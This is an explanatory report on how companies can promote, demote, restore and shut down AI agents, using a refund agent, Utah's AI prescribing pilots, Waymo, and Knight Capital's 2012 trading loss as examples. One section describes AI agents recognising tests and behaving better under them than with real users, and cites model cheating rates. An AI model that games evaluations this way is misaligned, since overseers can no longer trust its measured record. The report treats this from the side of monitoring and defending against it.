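
Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, an employee can pay it a month later, but by then the customer may have missed a bill. If the agent closes an account by mistake and cancels its orders, an engineer can reopen the account, but the items may have sold out. The request should therefore estimate how soon somebody would notice each kind of mistake, and what other people or systems might do with the result before then.

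ExxonMobil's two systems show how a company can weigh the evidence for a promotion. One works on data from drilling sensors. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it detects a gap, reads the logs to work out the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues judge it capable of working at the fourth level of the company's autonomy scale, but ExxonMobil keeps it at the third, so a person approves consequential repairs and can reverse them.

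They give three reasons why the third level is safe enough. Engineers can check the system's output against the real data, each component reasons through only three or four steps at a time, and the repairs are reversible. The system also acts under the identity of the person who made the request, has a limit on how often it can repeat a step, and keeps a log that nobody can alter.

But Zheng and colleagues also warn that an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data that depends on it, and can lower data quality without anyone noticing. Restoring the data afterwards doesn't undo a decision that somebody made from the bad data in the meantime, which is a good reason to keep a person watching even when every repair has an undo command.

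The other system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 written reports a year. It searches the reports, reads equipment drawings and runs calculations, such as sizing the tubing for a well. It could work at the third level, but ExxonMobil keeps it at the second, where it only gives advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source of truth, and many of them depend on experience that engineers have never written down. A wrong choice of equipment is also permanent once the equipment is down the well.

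Zheng and colleagues argue that a mistake at this level is only a flawed recommendation, which a person can catch. That protection is weaker if nobody can check the conclusions independently, because the engineer then has only their own judgment to rely on, and an engineer who has stopped reading the original reports will have less to judge by.

ExxonMobil would give the adviser more autonomy in individual workflows once automatic checks can reliably verify a narrow task and the company can reverse the result. A company could start the data system at the second level and move it to the third after building confidence and improving its means of undoing repairs. These conditions are sensible but require judgment, and two reviewers could disagree about when "confidence" is high enough. Counting cases can settle part of that disagreement.

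### How much a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers have checked n refunds and found no errors. The true error rate, p, is probably low but may not be zero. If errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the reviewers would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one error.

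Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table also gives the chance that reviewers would see no sign of an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

| Cases reviewed, no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
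| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

In October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, announced that Utah had authorised a pilot in which its AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

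If the first 100 cases are all clean, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 clean cases, it could still be as high as 0.6%. If an error affects one patient in 1,000, 500 reviews would more likely than not miss it. To have a 95% chance of seeing such an error, physicians would need to review about 3,000 cases, which would take 30,000 prescriptions at a 10% sample. The extra review of side effects should reveal errors that make patients ill sooner, but it won't help find prescriptions that simply don't work.

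The pilot doesn't require a clean record, either. With 95% agreement, physicians could disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, and the true disagreement rate could then be about 10%. Many disagreements will be harmless, since two competent doctors may choose different creams. The ban on serious adverse events therefore matters more for safety, but it is tested on the same few hundred patients. The best reassurance is what doctors knew about acne before the pilot. Nolla chose acne because doctors understand it well and have decades of evidence on the treatments. For a new drug, 500 patients would be far too few to justify the same freedom.

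Other companies in Utah face different tests. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which they review in advance, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The stricter test seems right for patients who could become seriously ill without their medicine, even though renewing a prescription is usually easier than choosing one.

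Doctronic's system renews nearly 200 common medicines. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may renew that class on its own. A good record with asthma inhalers is little help in judging renewals for high blood pressure. Small and large refunds also need separate evidence. If only 20 of the agent's 500 clean refunds were for more than $40, the upper bound on the error rate for those larger refunds is about 14%, and the approver should probably set the cap at $40.

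Experts may object to a pilot even when it has staged tests. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter to the state raising concerns about Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated the next day, acknowledged the members' clinical expertise and committed to addressing their concerns. For the refund agent, the approver should see any written objections from experienced refund staff and the team's reply.

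A team that wants a promotion shouldn't be able to change the test partway through. Suppose the refund agent makes a mistake in 1% of cases, and the company asks for 100 clean refunds in a row. A batch of 100 will be clean about 37% of the time. If the team can start again after each failure, it has about a 75% chance of passing within three batches, even though the agent hasn't improved. The company should fix the number of cases and the pass mark beforehand, and count every failure. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't alter its safety protocol unless every party, including two state offices, signs the change.

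Approvers can convert the upper bound on an agent's error rate into a dollar amount. If the agent pays 2,000 refunds a day and its error rate is at most 0.6%, it makes up to 12 wrong payments a day. With a cap of $50 per refund, these cost at most $600 a day. The head of customer service can compare that with the wages the company would save and the cost of the mistakes its employees already make.

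This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a faulty update that makes every refund wrong on the same afternoon. The cap and the stop protect the company against that, so even a very long clean record is no reason to remove them.

Collecting the evidence is practical for common tasks. At two minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 100 hours, and a busy refund desk handles that many cases in a day and a half. It is harder for rare tasks. If the agent closes five accounts a week, 3,000 cases would take more than 11 years. No company will wait that long, but it shouldn't treat 20 good closures as enough evidence. It can leave a person in charge of closures or make them less harmful, for example by adding a 30-day delay in which the customer can object.

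### How Waymo approves a driverless release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has to decide whether each new software release may drive without a person ready to take over. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria the company uses. Some cover the driving itself, such as the predicted rate of collisions, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often a car gets stuck. Others cover whether staff have done necessary work, such as analysing possible hazards or resolving known bugs.

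Senior people set the targets before each review. Each testing method has an owner, who recommends a target and later reports the result. A steering committee of senior leaders turns these reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. A team independent of the testers writes and challenges the overall argument that the process is safe. This is a more thorough version of the rule that the refund team shouldn't choose its own pass mark after seeing the results.

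Several of the targets come from human driving. In one test, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger ahead. A refund desk could similarly measure its employees first. If they pay 2% of refunds wrongly, an agent with an error rate below 0.6% would be an improvement. A better comparison would use employees who are rested and have time to read the complaint, because otherwise a company could justify a poor agent by overworking its staff.

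Waymo's approval also sets conditions on how the new software may run. The Safety Board can limit the total mileage, divide it between cities, exclude conditions such as dense fog, and release the software to a few cars at a time. Staff then compare the cars' performance with the predictions behind the approval, and they can suspend the service. The refund agent could begin in the same way, handling one complaint in 20 and starting with kettles before moving on to laptops. If its live error rate matched the forecast after two weeks, it could take on more. A small trial also gives approvers an alternative to accepting a weak request, which they will be tempted to do if they can only say yes or no.

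Favarò and colleagues say that none of the twelve criteria outranks the others, and that the leaders weigh them together. A single event can still block a release, and has done so. This flexibility may suit a company with years of driving data and many specialists. Most companies promoting a refund agent have neither, and a committee under pressure could use "overall judgment" to excuse any failed test. These companies would do better to make a few requirements absolute, including a working way to stop the agent and a payment cap it can't exceed.

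The guidelines contain no numerical targets, and all their authors work at Waymo, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. Waymo (2025) acknowledges in its summary that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a driverless car is ready. If so, companies that run office agents are unlikely to find a ready-made standard for those agents.

### The CSA's risk score and decision tree

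A company with dozens of requests needs a quick way to decide which deserve the most attention. The CSA offers a formula that multiplies four scores:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

The CSA scores its example refund agent at 12 and calls it medium risk, even though its own threshold for high risk is 7. A company that copies the example will therefore treat an agent that pays out money less carefully than the CSA's scale requires. Before using the formula, the company should either classify the refund agent as high risk or set a new threshold and explain why.

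Multiplying the scores can also hide how much oversight a system needs. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 4. An adviser with little autonomy (1) where mistakes are disastrous (4) can get the same combined score as an agent with great autonomy (4) where mistakes hardly matter (1). Yet the adviser needs an expert to check its advice, while the agent may need only a monthly look at its logs. The formula also treats a system with an autonomy score of 4 as twice as risky as one with a score of 2, which may be wrong because the scores only show order.

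The formula doesn't help companies judge whether an agent is ready, because none of its four factors measures the agent's record. An agent that has handled 3,000 refunds without a mistake gets the same score as one that engineers installed yesterday. Companies can still use the score to sort requests if they calculate it for the level of autonomy the team is requesting. Requests with high scores would then go to more senior people and require more evidence.

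A more serious fault in the CSA's decision tree, which uses questions about a task to suggest a level, is that it can assign Level 4 to a task whose limits nobody can define. Level 4 gives an agent more freedom than Level 3, so a task that is unfit for Level 3 because its limits can't be defined is also unfit for Level 4.

Suppose an agent may offer upset customers "whatever seems fair", and managers can't say what would be too generous. They can't program a limit, and the staff watching the logs won't know which payments should worry them. The tree therefore needs one more rule that keeps an agent at Level 2 or below if nobody can define the limits of its task. The managers could then learn from the plans that employees approve and reject, and perhaps write a limit later.

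### Reviewers who agree by habit

Clean cases are evidence of a low error rate only if reviewers would have noticed errors. In Anthropic's trial, only 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. If refund reviewers caught errors at that rate, 500 apparently clean cases would provide only as much evidence as about 68 reliably checked ones, and the upper bound on the error rate would be 4.4% instead of 0.6%. In general, if reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the upper bound after n apparently clean cases is about 3/(n × d).

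A company can measure d by planting mistakes. Suppose the security team slips 50 wrong refunds into the queue, blocked from being paid, and employees catch 40. They catch 80% of errors, so 500 clean cases count as 400, and the bound rises to 0.75%. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones. If the refunds are absurdly large, employees will catch them all and the company will overestimate its reviewers. Internal auditors, who take their own samples, could run the same test.

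Reviewers are also more likely to agree with an answer they have already seen. For part of the sample, the company could hide the agent's decision until the employee has made their own. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but a hundred such comparisons may be better evidence than a thousand quick approvals. Having two people review each case, as Nolla does for its first 100 patients, helps if they work separately. Two reviewers who each miss half of the errors independently will together miss a quarter, but the second reviewer adds very little if both trust the agent for the same reason.

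### Agents that behave differently under test

AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. An agent may be able to tell that complaints are invented, for example if every customer is called Jane Smith and every order costs exactly $50. It might then follow the refund policy carefully in the test and take more shortcuts with real customers. A test that the agent doesn't recognise can still mislead if it leaves out the angry, confused or dishonest people who write to a real refund desk.

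The best protection is to use real complaints wherever possible and to keep measuring after the promotion. If the agent made mistakes in 0.3% of test cases but makes them in 2% of live ones, the approver should stop relying on the test, whatever the cause. This is why physicians still review every case in Nolla's second stage, although the system no longer waits for them. A company that goes straight from approving every case to reviewing a small sample has no good way to notice a difference between the test and live error rates.

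### A new model needs new evidence

Waymo approves one specific combination of hardware and software for one use. Few companies are as strict with office agents, although the AI model inside an agent can change more often than a car does. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates that ranged from 0.8% for one model to 62.8% for another. These rates can't predict how often a refund agent would pay the wrong person, but they make it hard to justify applying one model's clean record to another. If the refund agent earned Level 3 with one model, the company has evidence about that model with those instructions and tools.

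The company can keep a few thousand old complaints with agreed answers and run the agent on them whenever anything changes, because starting again from nothing after every small change would be too slow. For a minor edit to the agent's instructions, a good result may be enough. For a new model, the company should also return the agent to Level 1 for a few hundred live refunds, because the saved complaints can't include new products or new kinds of fraud. Engineers shouldn't see all of the saved complaints, because if they adjust the agent until it gets every one right, they may only have taught it those answers.

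## Who may lower a system's autonomy, and who may restore it?

A promotion needs a written request, evidence and at least one signature. Under most proposals, a demotion requires much less. In Reavis's scheme for the CSA, an anomaly lowers an agent by one or two levels, and after an incident the agent stays at the lower level until someone has reviewed what happened. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share their work with AI, lets any team member demote an AI system without formal approval. A single critical error also demotes the system at once, as does an error rate above the limit for two work cycles in a row. Moving up takes at least three, five or eight cycles, depending on the level. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field.

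### Why a demotion needs less approval

The person who first notices a fault is often junior, and the company can lose money on refunds while that person waits for approval. A clerk who sees on a Saturday that three customers have each been refunded twice can't be expected to find the chair of the review board before acting.

A company can have reason to demote an agent that has performed well. Zheng and colleagues say a company may move a system back to an advice-only role if operating conditions change. For example, if the two employees who watch the refund agent's payments left, its record would be as good as before, but nobody would catch its next mistake.

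The case for easy demotion is weaker when the agent's work is urgent than when it can wait a day, as most refunds can. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair faults in a large cloud network. If they fail too often at one kind of fault, the software lowers their autonomy for that kind alone. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can fall back to an advisory mode, in which engineers carry out every repair. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that the agents cut repair times from hours to minutes for the faults they handle. Falling back to advisory mode during a major outage would therefore slow urgent repairs, so a company running such a network should prefer demotions limited to one kind of fault.

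### A trigger for the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent is at Level 3 and pays 2,000 refunds a day, each of up to $50. Each week, reviewers check a random sample of 200 refunds. The agent's normal error rate is 0.5%, so they expect to find one error, but in some weeks they will find two or three by chance. *The Digital Apprentice* describes a system that demotes a skill when the rate of human corrections passes a limit, so that chance variation doesn't repeatedly lower and restore the agent's autonomy. The company needs a similar limit for refunds, set high enough that two or three errors in a weekly sample don't trigger a demotion.

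If errors are independent, the number in a week roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k errors is e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!, where λ is the expected number. With λ = 1, the chance of four or more is

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 1.9%

Over 52 weeks, a rule that demotes the agent at four errors therefore gives about one false alarm. If the true error rate triples to 1.5%, λ becomes 3 and the rule fires in about 35% of weeks. On average, the agent runs with the fault for almost three weeks before it is demoted.

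| Demote at | False alarms a year | Chance of firing each week if the error rate triples | Average time to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 errors | 4.2 | 58% | 1.7 weeks |
| 4 errors | 1.0 | 35% | 2.8 weeks |
| 5 errors | 0.2 | 18% | 5.4 weeks |

The best threshold depends on what each kind of failure costs. A tripled error rate adds 140 wrong refunds a week, worth up to $7,000 in total. If a false alarm sends the agent back to Level 1 for a week, employees must approve 14,000 refunds. At two minutes each, that takes 467 hours and costs about $11,700 at $25 an hour.

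Lowering the threshold from four errors to three adds about $37,000 a year in false alarms and saves less than $8,000 each time the error rate really triples, so it pays only if that happens at least about five times a year. Raising it from four to five saves about $9,000 a year but costs about $18,000 each time the rate triples, so it pays only if that happens less than once every two years. Four is a reasonable choice for an agent whose error rate triples about once a year. With a cap of $500 instead of $50, three would be better.

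Checking more refunds catches more real problems without adding false alarms. If reviewers check 400 refunds a week and the company lowers the system's autonomy at six errors, the chance of catching a tripled error rate in any given week rises from 35% to 55%, while false alarms stay just under one a year. The extra reviews take less than seven hours a week.

Bara's rule of waiting for two bad cycles in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real problem. If the company demotes the agent after two consecutive weeks with three or more errors, it gets a false alarm about once in three years, but it takes nearly five weeks on average to respond to a tripled error rate. Bara's example uses two-week cycles, which would make the wait even longer.

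All these figures assume that reviewers notice the errors. If they have grown careless and catch only half, a tripled error rate triggers the four-error rule in about 7% of weeks, and in the other weeks the system appears to be performing well.

A single serious mistake, such as sending one customer's address to another or making a payment above the cap, should be enough to lower a system's autonomy, without waiting for a set number of mistakes. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), another proposal published by the Cloud Security Alliance, requires automatic demotion after any significant incident for agents at the highest of its four levels. The company has to write down beforehand what counts as significant, because the people running the agent will be tempted to argue about it afterwards.

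Some demotions can happen before any customer is affected. *Soei* (2026), a design for teams of coding agents, automatically demotes an agent if its scores fall when engineers replay old test cases, for example after a model upgrade. Engineers could test the refund agent the same way by replaying its file of saved complaints.

The company must also decide how many levels to demote the agent. After four errors of different kinds, the agent should drop to Level 1 rather than Level 2, because at Level 2 an employee approves the outline of a batch and may not see a wrong amount inside it. If all four errors concern laptops, the company can demote the agent for laptops and keep its level for kettles unchanged, as Malik's system does with kinds of network fault. In either case, the demotion should take effect as soon as reviewers find the fourth error, not at the end of the week. If the company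 is losing money every minute, staff need the kill switch instead.

### Who takes the work back?

The 467 hours of approvals are a week's work for nearly 12 people, and the company may no longer employ those people. In a survey of 350 executives at large companies, Gartner (2026) found that about 80% of organisations trying out or using AI agents and similar automation had reduced their workforce. The cuts may not have fallen on the people whose work the agents took over, but a company that gave its refund agent more autonomy to save wages has probably at least reassigned its refund clerks.

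If only four clerks remain, they can't spend two minutes on each refund. They will either approve nearly everything, which makes Level 1 a formality, or let a queue build up.

Bara's framework has the same problem. It requires a team to demote an AI system if the team lacks the people to check the system's output. But reviewers at Bara's third tier check only a sample, starting at 20%, while those at the second check everything, so demotion gives a team that is already short of reviewers more to review. The team can avoid this by giving the agent less work. The refund desk could leave refunds under $10 at Level 3, send the rest to employees, and tell customers to expect a delay of several days. Managers should choose such a plan when they request the promotion and name the people who would help.

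Those people also need to remember how to do the job. In a scenario that Bara invented to illustrate the framework, a software developer admits that they haven't written a certain kind of test from scratch for three months, and the team schedules a round of work without AI. A refund desk could work without its agent one day a month, which would also give the company a current human error rate to compare with the agent's.

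A harder problem is that managers may stop reporting errors. Under the four-error rule, the third error in a week costs the head of customer service only the refund, but the fourth also costs $11,700 in wages. They could easily avoid that cost by recording an overpayment as a goodwill gesture. Bara wants demotions to be routine and free of stigma, which would reduce the embarrassment but not the wage cost.

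The company can reduce the temptation by having the reviewers who count errors report to the risk team. It could also pay for the first week of extra staff from a central budget if customer service reports the errors itself. This slightly weakens the incentive to prevent errors, but the company also needs to hear about errors to prevent them.

### How often do companies demote agents?

Nobody seems to have good figures on how often companies lower an agent's autonomy. The number in circulation is Gartner's (2026) forecast that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous AI agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. Gartner thinks the root cause is that companies either lock agents down or trust them completely. The announcement gives no data or method for the 40%, and Gartner sells advice on the subject. The forecast also combines companies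 that lower an agent's level for a week with those that abandon it for good. Demotion alone would be a poor sign of failure, since a company with a sensible trigger will occasionally demote an agent that is working properly.

The best-known recent case, which is disputed, comes from Amazon. In early March 2026, its shopping site had several outages within a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder, citing an internal email and briefing obtained by the *Financial Times*, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that a senior vice-president had told staff to expect "controlled friction" in changes to the most critical parts of the site, according to documents obtained by CNBC.

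Amazon says the report of new approval requirements is false. In a reply that the newsletter Last Week in AWS dates to 11 March, the company says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says it has since updated its guidance to staff.

If the newspaper was right, Amazon lowered the autonomy of its coding tools by adding a human check, which it applied based on the engineer's seniority rather than the tool's record. Roytburg mentions no test that would end the arrangement. The check would also have needed senior engineers with time to spare. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a *Financial Times* article, notes that several engineers had blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents in their units.

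If Amazon was right, demoting the tool would have done little good, because it had only given advice and there was hardly a lower level to move it to. The useful remedies would have been to correct the wiki and to limit how much one mistaken change could break. Amazon's own reply is evidence for the second remedy, because in it the company concedes that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

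Other evidence comes from people with a stake in it. Malik describes automatic demotion in a working system but doesn't say how often it has happened or at what failure rate. *The Agentic Trust Framework* describes an unnamed healthcare IT team that had a near miss with an automated process with too many permissions. The team then introduced an AI agent with read-only access, and after two weeks allowed it to propose fixes for people to approve. This was a cautious start with a new agent rather than a demotion, but it shows that a company can respond to a scare without giving up on automation.

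### What should restore a level?

A demoted agent shouldn't regain its old level just because a few weeks have passed without problems. *The Digital Apprentice* requires it to meet the full promotion standard again, with a new human authorisation. Its correction rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. The second condition makes sense after a fault, but taken literally it would block an agent that needed no corrections in either period, because its rate can't fall below zero.

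The promotion rules in *The Agentic Trust Framework* would also suit restoration. To act without prior approval, an agent must spend at least four weeks at the level below, with more than 95% accuracy. The team must have found the root cause of any incident and verified the fix, and the technical owner, the security team and the business owner must all agree. However, the rules require a clean record only at the agent's current level, so reviewers could miss an incident at Level 3 once the agent is at Level 1. The restoration request should therefore include the record from the higher level.

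Before anyone repairs the agent, the company should find out what went wrong, if anything. *The Digital Apprentice* distinguishes between an agent that has got worse, experts who have changed how they work and a standard of assessment that has shifted. Suppose the company shortened its returns period but didn't update the agent's instructions. Reviewers will find many wrong refunds, but the company only needs to change one line in the instructions. If a new reviewer is stricter than the last, the agent may need no repair.

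The four errors may also have been bad luck. The company can check by reviewing another 1,000 refunds from the same week, which takes about 33 hours. It should expect five errors if the rate is still 0.5% and 15 if it has tripled. If eight or fewer errors count as a pass, an agent still at 0.5% passes about 93% of the time, and one whose rate has tripled passes about 4% of the time. The agent stays at Level 1 during the review. This check takes far less work than a week of approving everything, so it makes a cautious trigger less of a burden.

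The same test works after a real fault, using 1,000 refunds that the repaired agent proposes at Level 1. The company shouldn't require zero errors, because an agent with its normal error rate would achieve that less than once in 100 attempts. It should spread the cases over about two weeks, to include weekends and different kinds of complaint, and add the complaints that caused the original errors. If the agent fails, engineers should have to find and fix a problem before the agent is tested again.

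Approval figures can mislead at this stage. Employees who have suddenly taken back 2,000 refunds a day will be in a hurry, so they may approve more and change less, which can make the system seem to have recovered. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if unmodified approvals and rollbacks both rise, the evidence is against promotion. It also points out that an agent can reach 100% approval while people correct the same serious error each time before they approve. At the refund desk, for example, the system might enter the dollar amount for every payment in euros, and a clerk might correct each one before clicking "approve". The restoration request should therefore count corrections and later reversals separately.

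*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording every transfer of control, including the autonomy level in force, what people changed and any later reversal. A reviewer could then see that the agent's autonomy level for laptops has been lowered three times in a year. Each restoration may have looked reasonable on its own, but a fourth request should probably wait for a new design.

After a demotion, the chair of the review board should decide whether to restore the system's autonomy. The head of customer service should prepare the request but not decide on it, as with a promotion to Level 3. The pressure is greater after a demotion because every week at Level 1 uses 467 hours of the department's time, and a weak explanation becomes more tempting the longer the demotion lasts. The operations director is under the same pressure, though less directly, because the overspending also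 appears in their budget. The rule should therefore be stricter than for a first promotion to Level 2, which the operations director may approve.

Someone without a stake in the savings may decide too slowly, because they lose nothing by delaying. A long wait would also give managers a reason to hide the next problem. The chair should therefore have to answer within a fixed time, perhaps five working days after receiving a complete request. If the chair misses the deadline, the agent stays at its current level of autonomy and the request goes to the chief executive.

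### The demotion and restoration rows for the refund agent

The table below uses the same symbols as the promotion table. Anyone marked R in the row for demotion by a person can order a demotion alone. In both demotion rows, the head of customer service is Accountable for making sure the lower level takes effect and people are available to handle the refunds, but can't cancel the demotion. The risk team proposes the trigger and the chair of the review board approves it, so that nobody in customer service can raise the threshold after a bad week.

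The CTO is Accountable for finding the cause, because engineers do most of that work. The board's loss limit and the chief executive's power to override the security and risk teams apply here as they do to promotions. Raising an agent above the level it held before the demotion requires an ordinary promotion.

| Activity | Engineers | Refund staff | Head of customer service | Operations director | Security team | Risk and compliance | Chair of review board | CTO | Board |
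|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set or change the trigger | C | – | C | C | C | R | A | I | – |
| Demotion by trigger | R | I | A | I | I | I | I | I | – |
| Demotion by a person | R | R | A | R | R | R | I | I | – |
| Find the cause | R | C | R | I | C | C | I | A | – |
| Restoration to Level 2 or 3 | R | C | R | C | V | V | A | I | – |
| Restoration to Level 4 | R | C | R | C | V | V | C | A | V |

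## Who should hold the power to shut a system down?

Demoting a system after four errors in a week is fast enough for a fault that costs a company $1,000 a day. But if an agent starts paying hundreds of wrong refunds a minute, somebody has to stop it before anyone can reach the people who approved it. A company can prepare for this with pre-delegated authority, which means giving a named role the power, in advance, to act under stated conditions without asking anyone first.

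The power to shut a system down should go to someone who is on duty whenever the agent is working, can see what it is doing and has the login to stop it. That person will often be fairly junior. Firms that trade shares by computer faced this problem before users of AI agents did, and one lost more than $460 million because its system kept trading for 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

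Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it began handling orders with new code in SMARS, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, investigated and settled the case with the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

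A technician had copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code started the old function on that server. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and didn't retest the function.

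SMARS therefore kept trading after it had filled the 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The loss averaged roughly $10 million for each minute the system ran.

Several groups had a chance to prevent or stop this. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

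When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and exceeding the limit didn't block further orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about a second.

Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

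The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to such an incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff could have disconnected SMARS without understanding Power Peg if they had known that an account was far over its limit and that this was a reason to stop first and investigate afterwards. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded set profit-and-loss limits.

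A person with clear authority couldn't have prevented the whole loss. If someone had disconnected the system after five minutes, Knight would still have lost about $50 million at the average rate of loss. An automatic limit could have acted much sooner, so a company needs software that can shut a system down within seconds and a person who can do it when the software doesn't recognise the fault.

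### What trading rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The rule requires these brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, block orders that look mistaken or duplicated, and let only authorised people use the trading technology.

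The broker must also keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly and be the only one that can adjust them in real time. It may use another company's software, but it can't hand control to a sister company.

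At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC held was not the same as certifying that the controls did comply. The wording was an honest mistake. More seriously, the reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Yearly certification is of little use if nobody has tested whether the system can be stopped. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

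The American rule relies mostly on automatic limits. European law also requires a kill function. Since January 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

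The regulation requires compliance staff to have, at all times, either direct access to the kill function or contact with the people who have it, but it doesn't assign the function to one particular role. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds. The firm must test its contact procedures for evenings and weekends, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. If an algorithm repeats a strategy too many times, the software must disable the system until a designated employee turns it back on.

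Each year, the firm's risk managers must write a report that validates its algorithms, approval arrangements and business continuity plans. Internal auditors check the report and senior managers approve it. The firm must also test its continuity plans every year, which must include a policy for using the kill function and a way to manage the remaining orders and positions.

A kill function that only cancels waiting orders would have done little for Knight, because SMARS would have kept sending new ones. A firm also has to stop the software, and the regulation requires separate arrangements for that. Similarly, the refund desk can cancel queued refunds, but it also has to cut off the agent, and neither step recovers money customers have already received.

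*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), accepts a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which isn't binding, adds that a firm using a vendor's algorithm should be able to suspend or terminate it without the vendor's consent. That ability matters even more for AI agents, since many companies buy them from a vendor. The refund company should be able to cancel the agent's login to its own payment system even when the vendor's support line is closed.

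In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, expects both manual and automated kill switches. Under its *Algorithm approval process*, only a person may restart trading after either kind of stop. The PRA (2018) also expects a firm to assign an owner for these switches and have its board or risk committee approve the arrangements.

Written rules haven't always made clear who owns a control. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another British regulator, examined a sample of trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, lists unclear ownership of trade controls among the weaknesses. If firms with years of practice and a regulator watching them still have this problem, a company with its first AI agent probably will too.

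### What the written authority should contain

The authority should belong to a role, because any one person will sometimes be ill or asleep. For the refund agent, trained members of the security team can take turns as duty officer, with two deputies on call. All three need a login that works from home. The head of customer service shouldn't be the duty officer, because stopping the agent makes that department's queues longer. Refund staff should still be able to pause the agent, just as they can order a demotion.

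Giving more people the power to shut a system down means it can be stopped faster, but it also makes mistakes and misuse more likely. An attacker with a stolen login could shut down the refund desk on the busiest day of the year. A sensible compromise is to let many people pause a single agent but only a few stop all the company's agents.

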